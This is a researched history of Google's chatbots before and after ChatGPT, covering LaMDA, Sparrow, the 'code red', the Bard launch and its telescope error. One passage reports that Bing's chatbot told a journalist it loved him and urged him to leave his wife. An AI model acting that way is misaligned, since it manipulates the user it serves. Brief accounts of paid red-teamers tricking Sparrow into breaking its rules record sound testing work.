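# Google's response to ChatGPT and Demis Hassabis's account of the commercial AI race

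## The chatbots Google had built before ChatGPT and why it held them back

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Google, whose researchers had invented much of the technology behind it, already had its own chatbots but had let almost nobody outside the company use them. Over the next five months Google went through a reported internal emergency, launched a hurried public chatbot called Bard, and merged its two AI laboratories under Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of one of them. Hassabis ran the merged unit, Google DeepMind, until August 2026 and now chairs it. He has since said he would have kept AI in the laboratory longer and done more science with it. Google did keep its chatbots in the laboratory before ChatGPT, and its reasons for doing so affect how to read his account.

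### Language models and the two laboratories

ChatGPT and its Google counterparts are large language models, which are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and that can then answer questions and write. During training, the network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and each wrong prediction leads to a small correction in its parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Engineers don't enter grammar or facts by hand. To answer a question, the trained model generates a likely continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time.

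Language models produce likely text, which is often true but not always. When a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) give an example in *LaMDA*, a paper on one of Google's chatbots. One of them asked the chatbot about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and its draft reply said she had inspired Joan Miró. Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The sentence reads well, so a reader would have to check the dates to catch the error.

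All of these systems are built on the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Earlier language networks mostly processed sentences one word at a time, so they trained slowly and lost track of long passages. A transformer processes a whole passage at once and calculates, for each word, how much weight to give every other word. Those calculations can run in parallel on many chips, which let engineers train much bigger networks on much more text. Because Google published the design, OpenAI could build on it too.

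Google had two groups capable of building chatbots. Google Brain, a research team started in 2011, sat inside the company and close to its products. DeepMind was a London company that Hassabis had co-founded in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Google bought it in January 2014, after Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune (2026). DeepMind kept its own management and research programme, which later produced AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. So by 2022 Google was funding two separate chatbot efforts.

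### Meena, LaMDA and Sparrow

The Brain line began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube who wanted to build a program that could hold a convincing conversation. In January 2020, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described the result, Meena. It had 2.6 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Meena generated 20 candidate replies from up to seven earlier turns of a chat and sent the one to which the network assigned the highest probability.

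The team asked raters to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to that conversation, then averaged the two percentages. They included specificity because raters judged 70% of replies sensible even from a bot that answered every question with "I don't know". That bot's replies were never specific, so its final score was 35%. Meena scored 79% in free conversation, compared with 86% for people talking to each other and 56% for Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won a well-known annual contest five times. In one chat, Meena said that cows study "bovine sciences" at Harvard and that horses go to "Hayvard".

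Raters relied on common sense to spot errors, so the 79% is at best a loose measure of truthfulness. In Google's public announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) left factual accuracy to later work. Nobody outside Google could try Meena.

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, then joined the project. The team added data and computing power and renamed the system LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, presented it in May 2021 with two prerecorded conversations in which it played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena, and Google trained it for almost 58 days on 1,024 of its own chips.

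LaMDA produced a reply in stages. It generated several candidates, predicted a safety rating for each and dropped those below a threshold. It ranked the rest by quality, with good sense counting three times as much as specificity or interest. It then sent queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and revised its draft using the results. In the Gascoigne conversation, the searches found no support for the claim about Miró, and the final reply left it out. The reply instead mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, with a link to a museum page.

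Even with search attached, LaMDA made many unsupported claims. Thoppilan and colleagues had raters check its replies in 784 test conversations, and 73.2% of the replies that contained claims about the outside world had support in a known source. When the team had LaMDA speak as Mount Everest to teach people about the mountain, about 30% of its responses included facts that nobody could trace to a source.

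The safety testers, who tried to provoke the system into bad behaviour, mostly found common faults and missed rare ones. The paper ends its list of limitations by cautioning that this was "not the final version of LaMDA" but a recipe Google might eventually use to make products.

Google employees could chat with LaMDA. The public got limited access from 25 August 2022, when Google began admitting small groups of people in the United States who had requested it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). They could try three guided demos, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*: one for imagining a place, one for breaking a goal into subtasks, and one for talking about dogs. Google also gave some writers early access to an AI writing assistant. One of them, the novelist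 Robin Sloan, told Fortune (2023) that such systems impress at first and then disappoint "in a thousand little ways".

DeepMind's chatbot, Sparrow, appeared in September 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), which Hassabis co-wrote, describes how the team built it from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare several replies and pick the best, a second network learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the chatbot's parameters to favour replies that the second network scores highly. The team added 23 short rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings, and paid people to trick Sparrow into breaking one specific rule at a time. Sparrow could also run a Google search and show the evidence beside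 its answer.

When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. People trying to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, compared with roughly 24% for the model DeepMind started from. In a smaller check of 100 ordinary conversations, some of the authors judged about 80% of the answers true or mostly true. They warned that anyone looking for false answers would find them easily.

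Training raised Sparrow's bias score from 0.05 to 0.10 on questions about social groups where the right answer was "I don't know", largely because the model became less likely to decline to answer. A score of 0 is even-handed, and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. The rules caught individual offensive replies but could not catch a bias spread across thousands of replies that each looked harmless. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) presented Sparrow as a "research model and proof of concept", and DeepMind did not release the model to the public.

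LaMDA and Sparrow thus failed their makers' factual checks roughly one time in four or five. The checks differ, since an answer can have a source and still be wrong, so the figures can't be used to rank the two systems. But they give a sense of how reliable the chatbots available to Google's managers were.

### Why Google held them back

Those managers had to defend their caution to staff in early December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out. According to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) reposted, one of the top-rated questions at a company-wide meeting was whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had already had LaMDA for a while. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had similar capabilities but that a mistake would harm Google more, because people have to trust the answers they get from it.

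Dean told them that language models "can make stuff up", for example that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. He said factual errors mattered most for anything resembling search, while bias and abusive language mattered in other uses. He also spoke of "reputational risk" and of moving more conservatively than a small startup would. Curry (2022) reported in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* that James Manyika, another senior Google executive, made a similar case for caution at a conference that month.

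Google cited safety as a reason for holding back a chatbot long before ChatGPT, although an executive explaining a rival's success has an incentive to call his own delay prudence. Adiwardana and Luong wrote in January 2020 that Google was not releasing a demo of its chatbot Meena because safety and bias were difficult problems. MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* called this probably wise, and recalled Tay, a chatbot that was producing racist abuse within hours of Microsoft putting it on Twitter in 2016. The published error rates are also consistent with the safety explanation.

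Safety concerns explain why Google refused a general release better than they explain why it refused a small one. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, gives the fullest account of the internal arguments. The Meena team asked for a limited release like that of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2, which went to researchers first. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, recalled that Google's leaders refused, saying Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Giving a few outside researchers access would have put few members of the public at risk and might have revealed faults that Google's own testers missed, but it would also have let outsiders publish those faults. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had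 barred wider release for various reasons over the years.

By then, Google had grown wary of public disputes over AI. Its AI principles date from 2018, when employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for identifying targets in drone footage, and Google dropped the work. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, said that Google had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of large language models and complained about it to colleagues. Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. WIRED's reporters could not establish who had decided to quash the paper, or why, according to a passage quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*. BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reported that Samy Bengio, a research manager whom the team regarded as an ally, resigned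 the following April.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, concluded that LaMDA was sentient. He told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its annual conference in May 2022 but decided against it after his conclusions stirred up controversy inside the company. Google fired him that year, after he published his conversations with the system, and has said that his concerns lacked merit. He is the only named source for this account and has an obvious stake in it, but it fits with what Google did at the conference, which was to preview AI Test Kitchen and its guided demos.

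The least flattering explanation is that chatbots threatened Google's search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Google sells advertisements beside a page of links, and a chatbot that replies with one paragraph leaves less room for them and gives people less reason to click. In December 2022, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak described a pessimistic case in which language models could take market share and displace Google as people's way into the internet, though he was still confident in Google. In *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, denies that Google was cautious at all and says "they weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams and business models".

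Suleyman knew Google from the inside, but by then he had left to start a competing chatbot company. The Journal's sources, who include current and former employees, are more measured. They describe executives who worried that a public demo could hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising. But when the Journal explains a particular refusal, it cites safety, fairness or the Lemoine controversy, never advertising. Google also did not offer a public demo of LaMDA in Google Assistant, its voice assistant for phones and speakers, where it had much less advertising to protect.

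DeepMind is a partial comparison: it had no search engine to defend, but it belonged to Alphabet, and a scandal over Sparrow would have hurt Google. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who worked on Sparrow, told VentureBeat that DeepMind had held it back because the team saw "a lot of biases" in it, along with other flaws. His team had just published measurements of those biases. This is still the best evidence that at least one of the two laboratories was sincerely worried about faulty output.

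From 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer pressed Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, add it to Assistant and release a public demo, but executives repeatedly refused. Pichai personally asked them to stay, without promising a release. They left over the delay in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose software lets people talk with imitations of figures such as Socrates. "We decided we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup," Shazeer said later. He attributed Google's reluctance to a large company's doubts about launching a product that can say anything, when it had so much to lose and didn't know how much it would gain.

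That is a business calculation, but it includes the harm from bad output. A search chatbot's false answer about a medicine could hurt the user, draw press coverage, make people trust Google less, and eventually get advertisers' attention. An executive who wants to prevent any one of these has reason to delay the launch, so outsiders can't tell from the delay which one mattered. Pichai's remark about trust covers all of them. There is good evidence that Google's staff found real faults and that managers cited them years before ChatGPT, but too little to show whether managers would have accepted the same faults at a company with less to lose.

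### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI had less to lose than Google. Elon Musk and other technology entrepreneurs and investors had founded it in 2015, partly in response to Google's growing influence in AI. It had once been cautious too, and initially withheld GPT-2 from the public for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. But it released ChatGPT on a free web page where anyone who signed up could type whatever they liked. ChatGPT had learned from human feedback, by the same general method as Sparrow, and it hallucinated as Google's models did.

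OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, released to collect feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. "It's a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter less than two weeks after the launch, adding that much work remained on robustness and truthfulness. He and Dean largely agreed about the technology's faults. ChatGPT had already passed one million users in early December, within days of its release.

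## The "code red" of December 2022 and the launch of Bard

On 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the reporters Grant and Metz wrote in The New York Times that the chatbot had led Google's management to declare a "code red", which the reporters likened to pulling the fire alarm. Based on an internal memo and an audio recording they had obtained, they reported that Pichai had taken part in a series of meetings to set Google's AI strategy and had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT.

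The new assignments ran until Google's annual conference, expected in May. Staff from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with abuse and harmful content) and other parts of the company would help build and release new AI prototypes and products. Other employees were to build tools for making artwork and other images, to compete with OpenAI's DALL-E, which more than 3 million people had used. One executive, whom Grant and Metz did not name, described the effort as make or break for Google's future.

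The executives still worried about false and offensive answers. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* reports that they said they might limit a prototype to 500,000 users and warn them that it could produce such answers. ChatGPT had attracted twice as many people within days. Google's managers were therefore still considering something closer to AI Test Kitchen, with its small invited groups, than to OpenAI's open web page.

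### Who used the words "code red"

Grant and Metz attributed the code red to "management" without naming anyone. A month later, on 20 January 2023, The New York Times reported that Pichai had declared it. Pichai denied this at the end of March in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), an episode of the Times podcast Hard Fork. "I did not issue a code red," he told the hosts, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. He added that other people at Google had probably sent emails saying there was one, and that employees might use such a phrase to get things done.

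The newspaper then returned to its first version. Its article on the interview, *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (The New York Times, 2023), attributed the code red to "someone in management" and noted that Pichai swore it wasn't him. Newton ended the podcast wondering who had ordered it, and no executive has been documented as the source of the phrase. The phrase remained in use anyway, and Goldman (2025) treated the code red as settled history when she reported that Sam Altman was now raising his own alarm over Google's progress.

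Pichai's denial was narrow. In the same interview he said that he was "definitely asking teams to move with urgency" and that he wanted to pull the company's resources together to meet the moment. Newton had heard, though he gave no source, that many employees' promotions and bonuses now depended on meeting a goal related to AI. If he was right, this would have changed engineers' daily work far more than an alarming email.

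A memo and a recording support the account of the reorganisation. The evidence that it was called a "code red" is weaker, consisting of unnamed sources and Pichai's concession that colleagues had probably used the words.

When an interviewer asked him in September 2022 who Google's competitors were, he listed Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and TikTok, but not OpenAI. He later told Hard Fork that Google had followed OpenAI's earlier models and knew how good its researchers were, some of whom had once worked at Google. But he acknowledged that he had not expected the public to like ChatGPT so much. He said Google had perhaps looked harder at how such models go wrong, while users saw what they could do with them. This fits the history of LaMDA, which Google's staff had tested for faults for more than a year while almost nobody outside the company could use it.

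### How much of Alphabet's revenue came from search

The alarm makes more sense with the company's accounts in view. Alphabet divided its 2022 revenue as follows.

| Source of revenue, 2022 | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search and other | 162.5 | 57.4% |
| YouTube advertising | 29.2 | 10.3% |
| Google Network (advertising on other companies' sites and apps) | 32.8 | 11.6% |
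| Google other (hardware, apps, subscriptions) | 29.1 | 10.3% |
| Google Cloud | 26.3 | 9.3% |
| Other Bets and currency hedging | 3.0 | 1.1% |
| Total | 282.8 | 100% |

Alphabet reported $162.45 billion in search revenue, or 57.4% of its total revenue of $282.84 billion. This slightly overstates the share that a chatbot threatened, because Alphabet's search figure includes advertisements in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, and the company does not publish a figure for search alone. All advertising came to $224.5 billion, or 79% of revenue.

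Much of Google's search revenue depends on clicks, since advertisers pay when someone follows a sponsored link. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a startup building similar technology, told Grant and Metz that the threat to those clicks gave Google "a business model issue".

Even a modest shift in people's habits could have seriously damaged Alphabet's profits. If chatbots had taken a tenth of its search revenue, Alphabet would have lost about $16.2 billion a year, equal to more than a fifth of its 2022 operating income of $74.8 billion. Profit would have fallen by less than that, because Google pays browser makers and phone companies for the searches they send, and some of those costs would have fallen too.

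None of this had happened yet, and Google's executives were reacting to a forecast. Search revenue grew by $13.5 billion, or 9%, in 2022, and paid clicks rose by 10%. Alphabet told investors in the report that it might develop new AI products that could affect how much it earned from its users. A successful answer to ChatGPT might take clicks away from Google's own search page. Roose described this as the innovator's dilemma, the business scholar Clayton Christensen's term for the position of an established company whose best defence against a newcomer would undercut its own most profitable product.

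### The founders, the product list and the hundred days

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had given up their daily roles in 2019. In December 2022 they met with executives several times at Pichai's invitation, according to two people with knowledge of the meetings who spoke to The New York Times. They reviewed the AI product strategy, approved plans, and suggested ways to put more chatbot features into the search engine. Until then they had mostly visited the offices to check on experimental projects outside Google's main business.

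Pichai gave Hard Fork a calmer account of the same facts. He said that Page and Brin were active board members, that he had held a few meetings with them, and that Brin had been "hanging out with our engineers for a while now". Nobody has shown that Page or Brin overruled Pichai or set the launch date.

Page, at least, had wanted something like this for years. Vic Gundotra, a former senior vice president, recalled showing him a new Gmail feature around 2008. Page was unimpressed and asked why the program couldn't write the email for him.

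Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features, according to a slide presentation that The New York Times saw. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, a panel of executives that included Jeff Dean and Kent Walker, the company's chief legal officer, had met to review its projects. The slides listed an image generator, a third version of AI Test Kitchen, a tool for trying on clothes virtually, a green-screen effect for YouTube, a wallpaper maker for the Pixel phone, a program for viewing shoes in three dimensions, and several tools to help programmers write code or build their own AI prototypes.

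Most of these had little to do with ChatGPT. Google could hardly have conceived them all in under two weeks, so many were probably already under way, and the emergency gave them a deadline and a place on the slides. The planned search demonstration was the most direct answer to OpenAI. The code red therefore brought forward a range of image, video and coding tools that Google might have released anyway. It also started a hurried effort to produce a public chatbot, which Google's leaders had refused to do for almost three years.

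The pressure soon extended to existing products. Bloomberg's *Google’s Plan to Catch ChatGPT Is to Stuff AI Into Everything* reported an internal directive to build generative AI (software that produces text, images or video) into all of Google's biggest products within months. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, summarising that report, said this meant services with more than a billion users. On YouTube, for example, video makers would be able to change their clothes or the landscape behind them on screen. An order like this sets the technology and the deadline first, then leaves each team to find a use for the technology.

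In December 2022, Google gave Sissie Hsiao a hundred days to build a rival to ChatGPT, Paresh Dave and Arielle Pardes reported in Wired's *Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI* (2025). Hsiao was a vice president who ran Google Assistant and had been at the company for more than 16 years. Wired interviewed more than 50 current and former Google employees for the article.

The dates support the hundred-day figure, even though it is a round number recalled two years later. Google opened Bard to members of the public on 21 March 2023, a hundred days after 11 December 2022, which was eleven days after ChatGPT came out. Hsiao's team also already had a working conversational model, LaMDA. They spent the hundred days turning it into a product that strangers could use, which is a much smaller job than training a chatbot from scratch.

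### The announcement of 6 February

At the start of February, Pichai told investors on a quarterly earnings call that Google would release its latest AI to the public "very soon". The company followed up in less than a week (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). Pichai announced Bard on Monday 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's release.

In Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai described Bard as an "experimental conversational AI service" that drew on information from the web. Google was opening it to "trusted testers" that day, and the public would have to wait some weeks. Bard would run on a lightweight version of LaMDA that needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more people and collect more feedback. Pichai also promised that AI features would come to the search engine soon and that outside developers would get access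 to the underlying model from March.

The next day, Tuesday 7 February, Microsoft, which had backed OpenAI with about $10 billion, held an event for reporters at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Altman presented a version of the Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. CNBC's report, which Newsio reposted, described Google's announcement as an attempt to get ahead of this event. The timing makes that likely, though Google never gave it as the reason.

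In an interview with The Verge, Nadella called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped it would want to come out and show that it could dance. "And I want people to know that we made them dance," he added (Fortune, 2023). Pichai told Hard Fork the following month that it was a bit ironic for a company of Microsoft's size to call anyone else a gorilla, and that Nadella had probably phrased it that way so that interviewers would ask him about it. By the end of the year, Nadella attributed his challenge to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

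### The telescope error

Google advertised Bard on Twitter with a short animation in which someone asks the chatbot which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell their nine-year-old about. Bard replies with several points, and one claims that the telescope took the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system.

Astronomers took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system in 2004 with the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile, not with the Webb telescope, which was launched in December 2021. NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010) describes the planet as about five times as massive as Jupiter, in orbit around a brown dwarf, an object too small to shine as an ordinary star does. Astronomers argued for a year about whether the faint red spot was a planet. New images in February and March 2005 showed that gravity bound the spot and the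 brown dwarf together, and the observatory announced the result in *Yes, it is the Image of an Exoplanet* (2005).

Bard's sentence probably came from a September 2022 post headlined "NASA's Webb Takes Its First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World" (NASA, 2022). The post began by explaining that astronomers had used the Webb telescope "for the first time" to take a direct image of a planet outside the solar system. This was a first for the telescope, but a language model can easily reword it into a first for astronomy. Although the resemblance is close, nobody outside Google can confirm that Bard drew on this post.

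If that is what happened, access to the web was not enough to prevent the error. LaMDA's search step had caught the false claim about Joan Miró because nothing on the web supported it. A search about Webb and the first image of an exoplanet would have found plenty of pages that seemed to support Bard's claim, unless the reader noticed that they meant Webb's first such image and not the first ever taken.

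The error is poor evidence of how often Bard was wrong, because an advertisement is not a random sample of answers. Google's staff could have generated many replies and picked the best. The more telling fact is that they chose this one, about a well-documented subject, and that nobody checked it properly before publication. The example, which involved explaining the Webb telescope to a nine-year-old, was central to the launch, and Pichai had also used it in the text of his announcement.

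Reuters was the first to point out the mistake, shortly before Google held a second presentation in Paris on Wednesday 8 February, according to the agency's own report (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*). Several people on Twitter remarked that Google could have checked the claim by googling it (Olson, 2023, *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*). By then the advertisement had more than a million views.

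### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that Wednesday, more than its operating income for 2022. Its shares fell by as much as 9% during the day and closed nearly 8% lower, on almost three times the usual trading volume. Olson wrote that the shares had balanced out by the close, but that is inconsistent with a loss of $100 billion. Coulter and Bensinger reported that they were roughly flat after hours, so they had stopped falling but not recovered. The drop erased more than half of the 15% the shares had gained since the start of the year.

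Coulter and Bensinger gave two causes for the loss in Alphabet's market value, the error about a telescope and an event that "failed to dazzle". Headlines, less carefully, attributed the whole loss to the error. The day before the Paris presentation, Microsoft had shown reporters a search engine that already included a chatbot. In Paris, Google did not explain how or when it would add Bard to its own search engine. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, briefly presented slides of what Bard could do. One presenter had forgotten the phone needed for a demonstration.

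Investors were already worried because advertisers had cut their spending and Alphabet had just reported a disappointing quarter. King Lip, an investment strategist whose firm owned shares in Alphabet and Microsoft, said that people were beginning to ask whether Microsoft could threaten Google's main business, but he thought the concern might be overblown because Bing was still far behind Google in search. No one can say how much of the $100 billion loss came from each cause. The mistake probably mattered to investors mainly because it seemed to confirm their fear that Google had invented much of this technology but could not turn it into a product.

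### Whether the launch was rushed

Many Google employees criticized the Bard announcement on Memegen, an internal forum where staff post jokes about the company. They called it "rushed", "botched" and "un-Googley", according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio. One popular post, with a picture of a bird covering its face, read: "Rushing Bard to market in a panic validated the market's fear about us." Another proposed giving Pichai and the other leaders the company's lowest performance review grade.

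These posts probably overstate how unhappy employees were with Bard. Google had announced 12,000 job cuts the month before, about 6% of its workforce, and several of the posts complained about the layoffs and Bard together. Anger about the layoffs may have made employees harsher about Bard. The posts that CNBC saw were also the popular ones, which tend to be harsher than the rest.

But the week's events support the employees. Google announced a product that the public could not use, one day before a rival's event. Nobody caught a factual error in the main advertisement. Some employees did not know about the Paris event. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Google had been "scrambling" for weeks to catch up in search, and blamed the wrong answer on that rush.

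Google's reply did little to rebut the charge. A spokesperson said the mistake showed the importance of "a rigorous testing process", which Google was starting that week with its trusted testers. The spokesperson said Google would combine outside feedback with its own tests until Bard met a high standard for quality, safety and grounding in real-world information. Google was already advertising Bard's answers to the public when outside testing was only starting that week.

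Google rushed the announcement of Bard more than its release. The underlying model was almost two years old, and Google didn't open Bard to the general public until six weeks after announcing it on 6 February. A company in a complete panic could have opened it that day. The hurried publicity hurt Google before anyone outside its group of testers had used the chatbot.

### Errors in Microsoft's Bing

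Microsoft's launch was much better received, although its demonstration contained more mistakes. About a week after the Redmond event, the researcher Dmitri Brereton checked the answers Microsoft had shown on stage and published the results in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). Bing had got several figures wrong in its summary of the clothing company Gap's quarterly results, including the operating margin, which it gave as 5.9% instead of the 4.6% in the source document. Brereton also found faults in its descriptions of a vacuum cleaner and of nightclubs in Mexico City.

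Bing's error about Gap was arguably worse than Bard's. Bing had a single document that contained the right number, but gave a number that appeared nowhere in the document. The error could also have done more harm than a wrong answer to a nine-year-old about telescopes, because someone deciding whether to buy Gap's shares could have lost money by relying on it. Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview period and wanted feedback to improve the system.

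Bing had a different problem in long conversations. In mid-February, Roose, the podcast host, talked to it for about two hours, and it told him that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Microsoft responded within days by limiting each conversation to five exchanges.

Bard's error was ordinary by this comparison. Both companies had built their chatbots on language models that hallucinate, and both included false answers in their publicity within the same few days. Neither published an error rate that would allow a proper comparison of the two products. LaMDA and Sparrow had failed their makers' factual checks about one time in four or five, so a demonstration with several unchecked answers was quite likely to include a mistake.

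Google's mistake had worse consequences than Microsoft's, for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. Journalists caught it within two days, just before a live event, and it could be explained in one sentence. Microsoft's errors were in a table of financial results and went unnoticed for about a week. Its shares had risen around 3% on the day Alphabet's fell. Microsoft was also the challenger in search, so even a flawed chatbot could win it new users, while Google needed people to keep trusting a service most of them already used. Dean had warned staff of this in December, and investors seem to have agreed with him.

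### Testing inside Google and the opening to the public

CNBC reported in mid-February that, after the Paris event, Pichai had asked employees to spend two to four hours each testing Bard, and Raghavan had asked them to rewrite bad answers on subjects they knew well so that the model could learn from the corrections. Pichai told staff that about 80,000 people inside the company had helped test Bard by the time it opened to the public.

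Former employees told Wired that early versions of Bard fell back on crude stereotypes. When testers asked for a biography, it might describe someone with an Indian name as a Bollywood actor and a man with a Chinese name as a computer scientist. One former employee called the answers "just dumb" but did not think they were dangerous. Models pick up such associations from their training text, and DeepMind had measured a related bias in Sparrow six months earlier. The testing resembled Google's earlier work on LaMDA, but with far more people and far less time. It also took place after Google had announced Bard and promised the public a product within weeks.

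On 21 March Google let people in the United States and Britain join a waiting list for Bard. Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* was more modest than the February advertisement. The company called Bard "an early experiment" and this time deliberately published one of its mistakes. When asked for easy indoor plants, Bard had given the wrong scientific name for the ZZ plant. Google also said that Bard had helped to write the post and hadn't got everything right.

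Bard had several cautious features. It often let users choose among a few drafts of an answer. A "Google it" button suggested searches and opened them in a new tab, so that users could check the answer. Google limited the length of conversations, as Microsoft had done a month earlier. It also described Bard as a complement to its search engine, which encouraged users to check the chatbot's answers and kept them visiting the search pages that carried Google's advertisements.

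Reviewers were lukewarm, and many people found ChatGPT better. Pichai did not dispute this, telling Hard Fork that Google had put "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars. He said this was deliberate because he did not want to release a more capable model until Google was sure it could handle it. In February he had said that Google chose the small model because it needed less computing power and could therefore serve more people. Both reasons may be true, but he gave the practical one first and cited caution after the poor reviews.

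When Newton asked about a "green lane" to speed up reviews of AI products, Pichai said that Google was only removing bottlenecks and that its commitment to safety was unwavering. He also promised that Bard would soon move to PaLM, a more powerful family of Google models.

Google opened Bard fully on 10 May 2023 at its annual conference, the event that the December reassignments were meant to prepare for. It dropped the waiting list and made the chatbot available in more than 180 countries, as Fortune (2023) reported, with languages other than English to follow. Bard now ran on a new model, PaLM 2. Google also showed Help Me Write, a Gmail feature that drafts a whole email from a short instruction. Page had asked for such a feature some fifteen years earlier. Fortune observed that Pichai skirted Google's plans for search, the subject that much of the audience most wanted to hear about.

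## Safety review under deadline and the slogan "bold and responsible"

Before 2023, ethics reviewers at Google assessed AI projects against the company's AI Principles, the charter it adopted in June 2018 after the protests over Project Maven. The charter set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and listed four kinds of AI that Google promised not to build.

### How review worked before ChatGPT

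Six months after adopting the principles, Google said three groups shared the review work. A responsible innovation team, which included ethicists, social scientists and lawyers, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet advised on the technology. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases, including any that affected several products. By then, the groups had completed more than 100 reviews. Most projects passed, but Google held back a general-purpose facial recognition service because of unresolved technical and policy questions.

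According to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a review began when a team asked for one or when reviewers picked out a forthcoming paper or product. The reviewers worked out which principles applied, estimated the benefits and harms, and looked for precedents. They then decided whether the project could go ahead, and recommended tests or changes.

By 2022 Google's reviewers were scoring a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its likelihood and frequency, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). They also had to consider the harm of not launching, such as when a medical tool might help patients. They carried out hundreds of reviews that year. Most fairness consultations ended in approval, provided the team made the changes the reviewers suggested. LaMDA alone went through eleven reviews.

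The same document shows how a review could slow a product down. Reviewers feared that people would use Imagen, Google's system for generating pictures from written descriptions, to make faked photographs, pornography and stereotyped images, so Google stopped it from drawing people at all, even in internal tests. Employees who tried it were disappointed, especially because other companies' systems could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and showed that an existing program could pick out the photorealistic ones. Google then let employees generate pictures of people, as long as no face looked like a photograph.

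Stereotypes remained a problem. Early checks suggested that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Google decided not to release it to the public without further safeguards. Competitors' products had already put some pressure on the review, but the reviewers' concerns prevailed.

It is less clear how many products had to go through this process. Google's *AI Governance reviews and operations* describes a central team dedicated to reviewing new AI before launch. Two employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions for research papers, the cloud division's deals and products, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Google's own accounts mostly fit theirs. They describe teams requesting reviews, and *An update on our work in responsible innovation* mentions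 product teams that follow responsible practices "even if not in formal reviews".

The reviewers' influence is also disputed. In 2021, after Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led the Ethical AI team, had left, Google promised to double its AI ethics staff. A year later, some former members of the team told Tech Brew (2022) that they had seen little progress. Gebru argued that people who warned of harms had never had much power. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), reprinted from The Washington Post. In her view, Google had been slow because it had no business reason to risk its reputation. If she is right, Google lost less protection by speeding up its reviews than its published procedures would suggest.

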